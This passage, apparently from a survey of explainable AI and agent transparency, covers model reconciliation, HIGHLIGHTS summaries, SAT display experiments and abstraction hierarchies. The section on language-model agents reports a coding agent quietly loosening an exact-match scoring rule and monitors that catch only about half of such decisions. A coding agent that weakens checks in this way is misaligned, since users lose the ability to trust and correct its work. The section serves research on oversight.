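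The reduction in length also varies. In problems about a planetary rover, Chakraborti and colleagues removed ten facts from the user's model, and the smallest explanation contained only one or two of them. In a delivery domain with five differences, it contained four or five, so it was little or no shorter than a full list. A faster, approximate search sometimes found only three facts when five were necessary, so its explanations don't guarantee that the plan will look optimal to the user.

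The method fits Miller's account closely. It selects explanations by size and starts from the listener's beliefs. It is also contrastive, because it has to show that the plan is better than the alternatives. But the foil is every other possible plan, and ruling them all out may take more facts than the user wants. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets users name the foil instead. If someone asks why the robot did not take another route, the method adds a constraint requiring that route, and the planner finds the best plan that satisfies it. The user can then compare that plan with the original.

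### Does the system know what the user believes?

Model reconciliation depends on an accurate estimate of the user's model. If the system wrongly assumes that Fetch's user knows about the tucked arm, it will find nothing to explain and leave her puzzled, while the opposite mistake will waste her time with an explanation she doesn't need. The 2017 paper avoids the problem by taking the user's model as given.

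The first user studies, reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), used a search-and-rescue scenario in which a robot knows where rubble blocks a building and its human commander has an outdated map. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on a teammate's map. The 12 participants who only had to show that their plans were correct and optimal mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The ten who also had to keep information to a minimum mostly gave the smallest explanations that the algorithm would have found. People seem to select facts this way when communication is limited, but not automatically. Participants were also more confident that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments.

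Another 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They won 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for mistaking an optimal plan for a merely workable one or the reverse, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged the plans correctly. However, the study had no comparison group without access to explanations, so it shows that people can use such corrections but not how much they help. People also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map, because they, unlike the planner, couldn't easily tell that it was.

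A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the user expects, but this raised the plan cost. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Plans that were already optimal on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

Most of the commanders strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but a later comparison of planning software gives reason for caution about this result. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations from a language model helped people evaluate plans more accurately but had little effect on their trust, which depended mainly on whether the plans were correct.

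*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a single explanation based on an assumed user model can fail badly. In the study, 97 people tried to find out why a home robot had lost its internet connection. One group received a single explanation, computed on the assumption that they knew what the introduction had told them. The other group could choose up to four follow-up questions. On a four-question comprehension test, the first group averaged 0.30 and the second 2.60. Within the second group, the 11 people who stopped after one question averaged 1.18, and the 37 who continued averaged 3.02.

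The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the second group could see more information as well as choose it, and people who ask more questions may be more motivated. The baseline score of 0.30 is also odd, since guessing on four multiple-choice questions would normally produce a higher score. The study still supports letting users ask again when the first explanation doesn't address their difficulty.

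Researchers have tried several ways to handle an unknown user model. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), a system can look for one explanation that works for every model the user might have. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) argues that this requires either asking the user many questions or telling her a lot, and proposes learning from people's feedback how they are likely to react to an explanation.

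In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) represent the agent's estimate of the user's beliefs as probabilities and update it during a conversation. In their example, the user could hold any of eight sets of beliefs, all equally likely at first. The agent makes an argument that fits two of them, and the user rates her confidence in it at 0.6. The method adjusts this to 0.67 to correct for the way people misjudge probabilities. The two sets that fit the argument share that probability, about 0.335 each, and the other six share the remaining 0.33. In tests on data from 184 people, the method estimated users' beliefs better than earlier methods did. The tests didn't measure whether it leads to better explanations.

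In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) infer the user's mistake from her question. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model extracts the object and the action and checks them against the robot's records to see, in order, whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located such a cup in the room, and whether some requirement is missing. The explanation comes from the first check that accounts for the disagreement.

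Besch and colleagues also drop the assumption that the robot is right. If the robot refuses to open a drawer because its records show the drawer as already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the record. This is an improvement for a robot with imperfect sensors, but a mistaken user can also put a false belief into a correct model. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an experiment to measure whether corrections in both directions bring the two models closer to the truth as well as to each other.

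### Choosing moments from a long run

Users often want to know what an agent is generally like before they rely on it, without having a particular decision in mind. Watching it work would show them mostly routine behavior. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare their solution to the videos sports scouts make of players.

The method works on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to earn rewards. Many such agents have an estimate, in every situation, of the total future reward that each available action would bring. HIGHLIGHTS scores the importance of a situation as the largest of these values minus the smallest:

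importance = highest estimated value − lowest estimated value

The score is the difference in value between the agent's best and worst options. If the options have values of 10, 9.8 and 9.7, the score is 0.3, and the agent will do about equally well whatever it chooses. With values of 10, 2 and −5, the score is 15, because a wrong choice would make the agent do much worse. The user has not asked about the worst option and doesn't see it, so the method is strongly selective but only weakly contrastive.

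Amir and Amir used a program to pick out important moments from the play of agents in Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which players eat pellets in a maze while ghosts chase them. The program ran each agent through 50 games and scored every situation by importance. It kept five clips, replacing the least important whenever it found a more important one. Each clip lasted 40 steps, including ten after the important moment, so that viewers could see what led to the decision and what followed. After choosing a moment, the program skipped the next 50 steps so that clips wouldn't overlap.

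Five important moments may all be alike. If narrow escapes from ghosts score 15, 14 and 13, and eating a power pellet scores 6, the basic method may fill the summary with escapes. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary, and replaces that clip only if the new moment scores higher. It therefore compares the escape that scores 14 with the one that scores 15, and the pellet clip stays in the summary.

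To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were misleading in one comparison because the best agent took more risks early on and looked reckless.

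In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries helped people tell the two weakest agents apart better than the basic version did, but they had no such advantage in the easier comparisons. Many people explained their choice by saying they had seen the weakest agent get caught by a ghost. In both experiments, people's confidence did not reliably indicate their accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers can't tell what a summary has left out.

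### When the value estimates are wrong

The most serious weakness of HIGHLIGHTS is that the agent's own estimates determine what the user sees. Suppose the true values of three actions are 10, 2 and −5, but a badly trained agent estimates them at 10, 9.8 and 9.7. The situation scores 0.3 instead of 15 and drops out of the summary. The method therefore leaves out the moments when the agent can't tell good actions from bad ones, which is when it is most likely to make a bad mistake. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not recognise important situations, and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

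*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) instead estimates the agent's values from outside, by training several networks on recordings of its behaviour. This helps when the agent's own estimates are inaccessible. But if the recordings contain no examples of a dangerous situation, the new networks will also have little information about it.

Scoring a moment by the gap between its best and worst actions can mislead even when the value estimates are accurate. A car on an ordinary road can nearly always swerve into oncoming traffic, so if its actions have values of 10, 9.9 and −100, an uneventful moment scores 110. Amir and Amir recognise that their score makes less sense where an agent has many actions it would never consider. Comparing the best action with the second best would reduce the score in this example to 0.1. However, some situations matter for reasons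 that value gaps don't capture. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the highest-scoring moments in a Pac-Man game were right next to food or close to a ghost, which do not necessarily represent the states that a player should aim for. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses more than value gaps to select moments, so that users can see an agent's limitations as well as its best performance.

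Some later methods again use a foil, an alternative to compare the agent with. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents by showing situations in which they would act differently, which is more useful to someone choosing between them than two separate summaries. A paper on Bayesian policy summaries in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that selecting demonstrations by value gaps ignores what the viewer already believes, and instead selects them by estimating how they would change those beliefs. For teams of agents, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) cautions that showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately may not show what the team is most likely to do together. In a study, 20 participants rated a summary of the joint behaviour slightly higher for completeness,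 but not significantly higher on the other measures.

Language models can also write summaries of the patterns in an agent's behaviour. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, turned 50 recorded runs of an agent in a simple grid world into text and had a language model summarise them. They compared these summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people. About three-quarters of participants preferred the text, often because it interpreted the behaviour for them. However, when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, accuracy did not differ significantly between the text and video groups on any of the three questions, although the text group was significantly more confident on one. The text can also be wrong. One summary included the claim that the agent often checked for walls, which none of the three experts who reviewed it accepted.

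### Decisions in a language-model agent's run

A language-model agent usually has no table of estimated values for its possible actions, so a program can't calculate the HIGHLIGHTS score for its run. The program can instead base its measure of importance on the user's instructions. In *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for watching long-running agents, an automated manager breaks the task into criteria it can check, looks for evidence on each one in the agent's transcript and files, and reports its judgements.

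In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for individual decisions that a user should verify. For instance, a coding agent that is meant to count only exact matches as correct might start accepting answers with a similar meaning. The program would still run, but its scores would no longer measure exact matches.

The method first uses fixed rules to divide the record into small units, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a command with its result. Fixed rules also connect each request with the actions and responses that followed it, and group these by task. A language model then reads the organised record, identifies the decisions that need checking and points to the evidence.

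One of their tests uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitoring model is given only the record from before the objection and has to identify the decision the user objected to. Organising the record improved the scores of seven of the eight models, but the best score was only 0.52 out of 1, so a user who relied on such a monitor would still miss many decisions that mattered.

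The sessions also contain only decisions that users noticed and disliked, while a monitor would be most valuable for the decisions they overlooked. The benchmark partly covers overlooked decisions with a separate set of 500 changes that the researchers planted in working software. Each change contradicts the documentation, but the program still passes its existing tests.

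## How much an operator needs: state, reasoning and forecast

An operator who supervises an agent while it works can't wait for a summary of the run. She has to keep up with the agent as the situation changes, often while doing other jobs, and decide in time whether to step in. Researchers who study how people work with machines describe the knowledge she needs as situation awareness. In a theory from 1995, Endsley divided it into three levels:

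- Perception means noticing the relevant things in the surroundings and the state they are in.
- Comprehension means understanding what those things amount to, given the person's goals.
- Projection means predicting what will happen next.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates the theory with a military pilot. The pilot sees three enemy aircraft flying close together, infers their likely purpose from their position, and predicts whether they will attack. Each level depends on the one before, since a pilot who has missed the aircraft can't understand what they are doing or predict what they will do next. Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking people what is happening, why, and what will come next.

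### Three levels of information about an agent

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, applied the theory to people who supervise agents. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, sorts what a display can show into three levels:

- Level 1, state: what the agent is doing, what its goals are and what it proposes to do next.
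- Level 2, reasoning: why it chose that course, including constraints such as fuel or terrain.
- Level 3, forecast: what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Each level of information supports the matching level of the operator's situation awareness. Unlike Endsley's levels, these levels don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons.

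The model's goal is calibrated trust, so Chen and colleagues do not expect more transparency always to increase trust. They judge a display by the decisions people make with it. An operator can accept or override a correct recommendation, and accept or reject a wrong one. She can also reject a wrong recommendation but choose another wrong answer. This error is easy to overlook, and it can't occur in an experiment where the only alternative to a wrong recommendation is the right answer.

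### One display at all three levels

Suppose an operator at a military base supervises a group of unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles. Something has moved near the fence, and an agent proposes sending one of them to look. Chen and colleagues collect design ideas, many from Kilgore and Voshell, for the kind of display this operator would use.

With state information alone, the operator sees a map with the proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once she confirms the plan. The display also shows the current goal and each vehicle's fuel and speed. She can tell that the agent proposes sending an aircraft from the far side of the base, but not why it chose the aircraft over a ground vehicle much closer to the fence.

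Reasoning information explains the choice. The size of each icon now shows how soon the vehicle could arrive, and its opacity shows how well its equipment suits the job. The closest vehicle has a large but faint icon, so the operator can see that it would arrive first but lacks the right sensor. A grid of coloured blocks shows how much of the aircraft's fuel each planned task will use, with grey blocks for the reserve and a red line at the level where the aircraft has to refuel. If the new task would take the fuel below the line, the blocks beneath it turn red.

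Forecasts add a timeline for the inspection, an estimate of its chance of success, and a wide band around any part of the path that the aircraft may not follow exactly. A colour-coded list shows how reliable the information behind the plan is. If the weather report is several hours old, it appears in red, and the operator might ask for a new one before she confirms.

Reasoning information also lets an operator correct the agent. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three research programmes that used the model, gives the example of a plan based on three constraints. An operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of them doesn't matter can tell the agent to ignore it. Without an explanation, she might not realise the agent was taking it into account.

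The levels overlap. Chen and colleagues class the fuel blocks as reasoning, although the blocks predict future consumption, and they list the agent's past performance under both reasoning and forecasts. Uncertainty belongs to the forecast level, but an agent can also be uncertain about the present, such as the exact position of a hazard. Two displays can therefore both be described as showing level 3 and have little in common.

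### Choosing between two plans

The best-known test of the model is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and offered another as its second choice. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display for each block:

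- The basic display showed only the plans.
- The reasoning display added how factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities had influenced the recommendation, using text and a chart with wedges of different sizes.
- The fullest display also showed what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The recommended plan was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Participants received four messages before each mission, two of which were relevant to the choice.

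Bhaskara reports the rates at which people accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones. The last column of the table combines these rates into the average number of right decisions per block.

| Display | Correct use | Correct rejection | Right decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

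People with the basic display did only slightly better than if they had accepted every recommendation, which would have made them right five times out of eight. Adding the agent's reasoning improved both correct use and correct rejection. Adding uncertainty as well raised correct rejection by 14 points. It made no significant further difference to correct use, so it did not merely make people suspicious of the agent, which would have led them to reject more of its good plans too.

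Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload as they added information. On the trust questionnaire, people's trust in how the agent analysed information stayed the same. They trusted its suggestions and decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, even though the agent was wrong equally often in every block. By Chen and colleagues' standard, higher trust is not a benefit in itself. Stronger evidence of a benefit is that people rejected more of the agent's mistakes even though they trusted it more.

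### Separating forecasts from uncertainty

The fullest display in that experiment mainly added uncertainty, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of showing predicted outcomes. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified display, adding predicted outcomes and uncertainty in separate steps. One display showed the plans and the reasoning, another added how well each plan was likely to work, and a third also showed what was uncertain and what the agent had assumed. For example, it might show that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent had assumed the vehicles would find the missing man quickly.

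People again made the best decisions with the fullest display, with no increase in workload, but this time they took significantly longer. They also rated that display lowest for usability. Bhaskara cautions that the report available in 2017 did not give full statistics, so it was unclear which of these differences were significant.

Uncertainty did less for people watching a robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants looked out for threats in a simulated environment while they kept track of the robot on a display of simple icons. Each person used four versions of the display:

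- state only
- state and the main reason for the robot's current action, such as saving time or resources
- state, reason and predicted outcomes, such as how much of its resources the robot would use
- all of this, with uncertainty.

The simulation paused when the robot met an obstacle, and participants answered questions about it. Perception was the same with all four displays. Adding predicted outcomes improved people's ability to say what would happen next, as the model would suggest. It also improved their understanding of the robot's reasoning. The model would suggest that adding the reason itself (level 2 information) should improve that understanding, but it did not. Perhaps seeing the predicted drawbacks of an action made the reason for it clearer.

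Adding uncertainty to the display did not further improve situation awareness. Trust was highest with predicted outcomes and fell slightly, but not significantly, when uncertainty was added. These participants only had to follow what the robot was doing, whereas those in the experiments on plans had to decide whether to reject a recommendation. Knowing where the agent is unsure is clearly useful for that decision.

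### When more reasoning stopped helping

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested small additions to an agent's explanations. Their 60 participants, aged 18 to 32, supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated town. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever there might be danger ahead, and the participant could accept it or stay on the original road. At the same time, participants watched camera images for threats and answered questions from their command.

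Wright and colleagues assigned 20 people to each of three versions of RoboLeader's message. Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour, with six suggestions in each. Two of the six were wrong, usually because the danger was no longer there. Messages from command included the information participants needed to recognise these errors.

| RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Right decisions, out of 18 | Trust score, from 12 to 84 |
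|---|---|---|---|
| Change of route recommended | 3.25 | 14.1 | 58.6 |
| The same, with a reason such as dense fog | 1.14 | 15.7 | 54.4 |
| The same, with the reason and the age of the report | 2.65 | 14.7 | 61.6 |

When people were given a short reason, they accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions, probably because they knew what to check. People who read only that a change is advisable have to consider everything that might be wrong, but if they also read that RoboLeader is avoiding fog, they can look for a message about fog from command. The overall improvement in right decisions was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

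Most of the benefit disappeared when the message also gave the report's age, such as one, four or six hours. Participants who saw the age accepted significantly more wrong suggestions than those who saw only the reason, and they trusted RoboLeader significantly more. Wright and colleagues think that participants had no clear way to tell what a four-hour-old report of fog meant for the road now, and that this ambiguity encouraged complacency, a tendency to go along with the agent without checking.

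Some of the errors counted as complacency may have been caution. The researchers had told participants nothing about conditions on the detour except that it was at least as safe as the original road, so taking it was a cautious choice for anyone unsure whether an old report still held. The higher trust scores fit the researchers' interpretation better, but they don't rule out caution.

In a second experiment, participants could see possible dangers on both routes. Giving a reason now had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, and adding the age of the report again seemed to make decisions quicker and worse. When RoboLeader gave reasons, people whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency to complacency did better than those with a high tendency. The value of an explanation evidently depends on what else the operator can see and how prone the operator is to complacency.

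Forecasts can also fail to help. Bhaskara describes an earlier pair of experiments by Wright's group in which participants planned routes for a team of soldiers. In the experiment where the team included a robot, participants used less fuel when the display explained the agent's reasoning. When the display also predicted how each route would affect the remaining resources, they used more fuel than with the reasoning alone. Battery use showed no such differences.

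### Licensed crews and ship navigators

Much of this evidence comes from students and other volunteers with an hour or two of training. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) instead tested licensed operating crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant.

Skraaning and Jamieson's first two experiments concerned automation that controls individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, which keep a quantity like a water level steady, and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. Crews performed better when the display showed what this automation was doing. In the third experiment, the automation was closer to an agent. It took over the plant's operation and carried out written procedures step by step, while separate displays showed its activity. The benefits did not appear again, and Skraaning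 and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that what works for simple automation will work for agents.

The third experiment differed from the others in at least its automation and its display. Crews may have needed different information about a system that had taken over their work. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), a dissertation from Delft, treats an agent's autonomy and its interdependence with people as determining what people need to know about it. Alternatively, the information may have been useful but too far from the controls and readings the crew was watching. The result does not show which explanation is right.

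The results for ships were more favourable. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret the displays of a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

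More information improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic made everything harder except understanding the system's reasoning, where the fuller displays cancelled out its effect. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning, so the researchers advise care in time-critical work. The task was to interpret the display, so the experiment measured whether and how quickly navigators understood a manoeuvre, not whether they would have stopped a bad one.

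### Workload and time

By 2017, Bhaskara had found only five studies that compared levels of agent transparency. The results generally favoured showing the agent's reasoning, but the fullest display was not always the best, and findings on trust and usability were inconsistent. The literature has grown slowly, and the systematic review in van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, covers 17 articles.

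Chen and colleagues expected more information to raise workload, because the operator has more to read, but most of the experiments did not find this. An exception is a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues of people who used an automated system to classify targets. They performed better when given information about the sensors' accuracy and the system's uncertainty, but they took longer and had a higher workload.

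| Experiment | Workload with more information | Time to decide or understand |
|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues, classifying targets | Higher | Longer |
| Mercado and colleagues, choosing plans | No increase | No increase |
| Stowers and colleagues, choosing plans | No increase | Longer |
| Selkowitz and colleagues, following a squad robot | No difference | Not reported |
| Wright and colleagues, convoy with limited information | No difference | No overall difference |
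| van de Merwe and colleagues, interpreting ship displays | No increase | Longer with reasoning |

Extra information more often adds time than workload. The two are related, because people can often avoid feeling overloaded by taking longer if the task allows it. In Wright and colleagues' simulation, everything paused from when a participant acknowledged a suggestion until they made a decision, whereas a real convoy would have kept moving towards the fog.

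The workload measures may also have missed small effects. Wright and colleagues gave their questionnaire after all three missions, and the extra information was only a few words about every five minutes. They also found no difference in pupil size and eye movements, which can indicate mental effort, but they had complete eye data for only 12 people in each group. Their main sample was only large enough to detect a medium-to-large effect reliably. The results are good evidence that a well-designed explanation need not overload an operator, but weaker evidence that operators can absorb a steady stream of explanations during an emergency.

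### Why the results conflict

Most of these experiments add each level of information to the previous ones, so a display with forecasts also shows the reasoning and the state. The amount and kind of information therefore change together. If people do worse with the fullest display, the forecast may have misled them, or there may have been too much to read. If they do better, the forecast may have helped only because the reasoning explained it.

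An experiment would need four displays to separate these effects: state alone, state with reasoning, state with a forecast, and all three. The usual experiments leave out state with a forecast, the combination Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested it. Keeping the amount of text about the same in every display would further improve the experiment.

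The researchers also added different information at the top of their scales. Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty, Selkowitz and colleagues first added predicted use of resources, and Wright and colleagues added the age of a report, which is more like further reasoning than a forecast. A designer could not use an average across such studies to decide whether to include any one of these.

The layout also differed between the experiments. Mercado and colleagues put information in text, in a chart and on the vehicle icons. Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to a separate area below the map and used text and sliding bars. Response times rose in the later experiment but not in the earlier one. Stowers and colleagues had also changed the information shown, so it is unclear whether the layout was responsible. How best to draw uncertainty is a separate problem, and a poor drawing can hide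 the value of useful information.

Differences in time pressure make the results even harder to compare. The same explanation can help people choose between plans and hinder them during a sudden manoeuvre. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving reasoning and forecasts while people are planning or facing high uncertainty, and short messages about the agent's state while it is carrying out a plan. It also recommends showing less to people who know the task well, because they can infer much of the rest. The paper does not test these recommendations in an experiment, but the ship navigators' slower comprehension gives some support to the advice about timing.

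The kind of mistake the agent makes probably matters too. In both the plan and convoy experiments, the agent was wrong because of something the participant could learn from a message. The agent's reasoning is especially useful then, since the operator can compare it with what she knows and see what the agent left out. She has less to compare it with if a sensor is faulty and she has no other source of information. The agents were also wrong about a third of the time, so participants got regular practice rejecting their suggestions. An operator whose agent fails once a month might read the same explanations much less carefully.

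## Levels of detail: grouping, averaging and summarising

The operator displays differed mainly in the kinds of information they added. A designer can also keep the same information and describe it more coarsely. This is called abstraction, a word that covers three operations, each of which loses different information. Suppose R5 has just turned 40 degrees to the right because an infrared sensor on its left side detected a wall.

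- Moving up a hierarchy replaces a step with the goal it serves: "avoiding an obstacle". The viewer no longer knows how R5 avoided it.
- Aggregation replaces many events or readings with one figure, over a period of time or a group of robots: "nine obstacles avoided in the last minute". The viewer loses the individual cases and their order.
- Translation replaces an internal variable with everyday words: "there is something close on my left". The viewer loses precision, because the same words cover a range of readings.

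Most displays combine these operations. The count of nine obstacles names a goal, adds up events and uses everyday words, so it has all three kinds of loss.

### One stretch of behaviour at three levels

Suppose R5 is roaming, gets too close to a wall, backs away and carries on. A display can show these few seconds at different levels of the robot's plan. The sub-plans and actions in this table are illustrative.

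| Drive | Sub-plan | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| Roam | Head for open space | Read the distance ahead, set the speed, drive forward |
| Emergency avoid | Get clear of the obstacle | Stop, reverse, compare the left and right corner sensors, turn right 40 degrees |
| Roam | Head for open space | Read the distance ahead, set the speed, drive forward |

The drives are enough for someone who just wants to know what the robot is doing. But suppose the sensor on the right has failed and always reports free space. R5 will turn right every time and may trap itself in a corner. At the level of drives, the viewer sees R5 alternate between the Roam and Emergency avoid drives, which also happens in any cluttered room. The sub-plans look normal too. Only the individual actions show that R5 keeps making the same turn.

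The lowest level is not always the most revealing, even for an expert. If R5 has not tried to detect a person for ten minutes, an operator can see this at once in a list of drives, but could easily miss it among thousands of single actions.

### Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy

R5's hierarchy describes the robot's decisions. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, developed a hierarchy that describes the system someone has to control, such as a power station. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) explain that every level describes the same system in its own terms. Each level describes the purpose of the level below it and the means of achieving the level above it.

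Vicente and Rasmussen list five levels that researchers have found useful for industrial processes. A cold store, a place where R5 might work, can serve as an example.

| Level | What it describes | In a cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keep food frozen |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Remove heat as fast as it enters |
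| Generalised function | The basic functions of the plant | Cool the air, circulate it, defrost the coils |
| Physical function | The components and their connections | A compressor, cooling coils and two fans |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | Fans above the door, ice on the coils |

If someone asks why a fan is running, the answer is one level up (to circulate the air), and if they ask how the store removes heat, the answer is one level down (by cooling the air and circulating it).

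The hierarchy came from research on accidents. The Risø group began in the 1960s by studying equipment reliability, particularly in nuclear power plants. They then reviewed 29 nuclear cases with major consequences and 100 air transport accidents, and found that people had made the critical errors in unfamiliar situations that the designers had not foreseen.

Control-room designers often chose what to display by listing possible faults and working out what an operator would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that this method cannot help with a fault that nobody listed. They propose showing the relationships that hold while the system is working properly, because a fault will break at least one of them. In a cold store at a steady temperature, the heat leaving must equal the heat entering. If a display shows 12 kilowatts entering and 9 leaving, the operator knows that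 something is wrong, even if no designer anticipated the cause, such as a torn door seal. She can then move down the levels to find it.

The upper levels therefore do more than simplify the lower ones, since they show the heat balance, which no single component's reading contains. The operator still needs the lower levels, because a screen that reported only "food frozen: yes" would not help her find or fix the problem if the answer changed to no. Vicente and Rasmussen cite the Law of Requisite Variety, the control theory principle that a complex system needs a complex controller. The machine or the operator still has to deal with any complexity that a designer leaves off the display.

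Ham and Yoon (2000), in *The effects of Providing Functionally Abstracted information in process control tasks*, also argue that displays should show a system's functional structure, because operators need it to solve problems that routine procedures don't cover. The approach is harder to apply in large plants. Upton and Doherty (2006) note that research on graphical displays had concentrated on fairly small systems with few variables. When they designed a display for a semiconductor factory, they had to adjust the method and split the information across several views.

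*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues that the meanings of the levels and the relations between them are too vague. In the cold store, for example, "circulate the air" could be a basic function of the plant or a description of what its fans do, so two designers could place it at different levels and produce different displays. Vicente and Rasmussen allow the number and content of the levels to vary between fields, which makes the framework more flexible but does not settle such cases.

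An operator supervising an agent that runs the cold store would need both kinds of hierarchy, because the agent's plan might show it defrosting the coils as intended while the heat balance showed the store warming up.

### Averages and exceptions

The group averages that Theodorou and colleagues suggest can hide a failing robot. Suppose 20 robots are searching a building. Nineteen have batteries at 80% and one is at 4%. The average is (19 × 80 + 4) ÷ 20 = 76.2%, which looks healthy, although one robot is about to stop.

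The problem gets worse as the group grows. With 199 robots at 80% and one at 4%, the average is 79.6%. Other summaries would reveal the failing robot, but they have their own blind spots:

| Summary | 19 robots at 80%, one at 4% | All 20 at 76.2% | Ten at 80%, ten at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.2% | 76.2% | 42% |
| Minimum | 4% | 76.2% | 4% |
| Number below 20% | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The average can look normal even when one robot's battery is failing. The minimum shows that failure, but it can be the same whether one robot is failing or ten. A broken gauge stuck at 0% would also keep the minimum at 0% and hide any real failure. The count of exceptions differs depending on whether no robots, one or ten are failing, but it also depends on where the designer sets the limit. With a limit of 20%, for example, a robot at 21% would not be counted.

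The best summary depends on what the operator is deciding. The average is useful for estimating how much more work the group can do, provided the robots can take over each other's jobs. The operator needs to see the exceptions to decide whether to send someone to collect a robot. A short line such as "average 76%, one robot below 20%" supports both decisions.

Averages over time have the same weakness. Suppose R5's motors draw 0.5 amps for 58 seconds and 5 amps for the two seconds when the robot is jammed. The average for the minute is 0.65 amps, and only the peak shows the jam. Totals also discard the order of events. If two drives have each run ten times, their glow in the plan editor ABOD3 does not by itself show whether one followed the other or they kept interrupting each other, the kind of interaction that caused R5's collisions.

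A completion bar, which aggregates progress, can also mislead when the agent has misunderstood the task. Suppose an operator asks a robot to search the 40 rooms in the east wing of a building, but the robot searches the 40 rooms in the west wing instead. After 30 rooms, the bar shows 75%, although the robot has searched none of the rooms the operator wanted. The calculation is correct, but both the number of rooms searched and the total come from the robot's own plan.

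The bar would show the operator if the robot had stopped, but not if it was working steadily towards the wrong goal. Labelling the bar "west wing: 30 of 40 rooms" would let her compare the goal with her request and notice the mistake, as would a map of the rooms searched. But if the robot had mislabelled the wings on its map, both displays could repeat the error, and she would need independent evidence such as a camera image.

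### One robot journey in two versions

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, developed a method for describing a robot's journey in words. Their robots escort visitors and carry objects around buildings at Carnegie Mellon University, and different people there want different accounts of what the robots have done. The method has three settings, which together make up what the researchers call the verbalization space:

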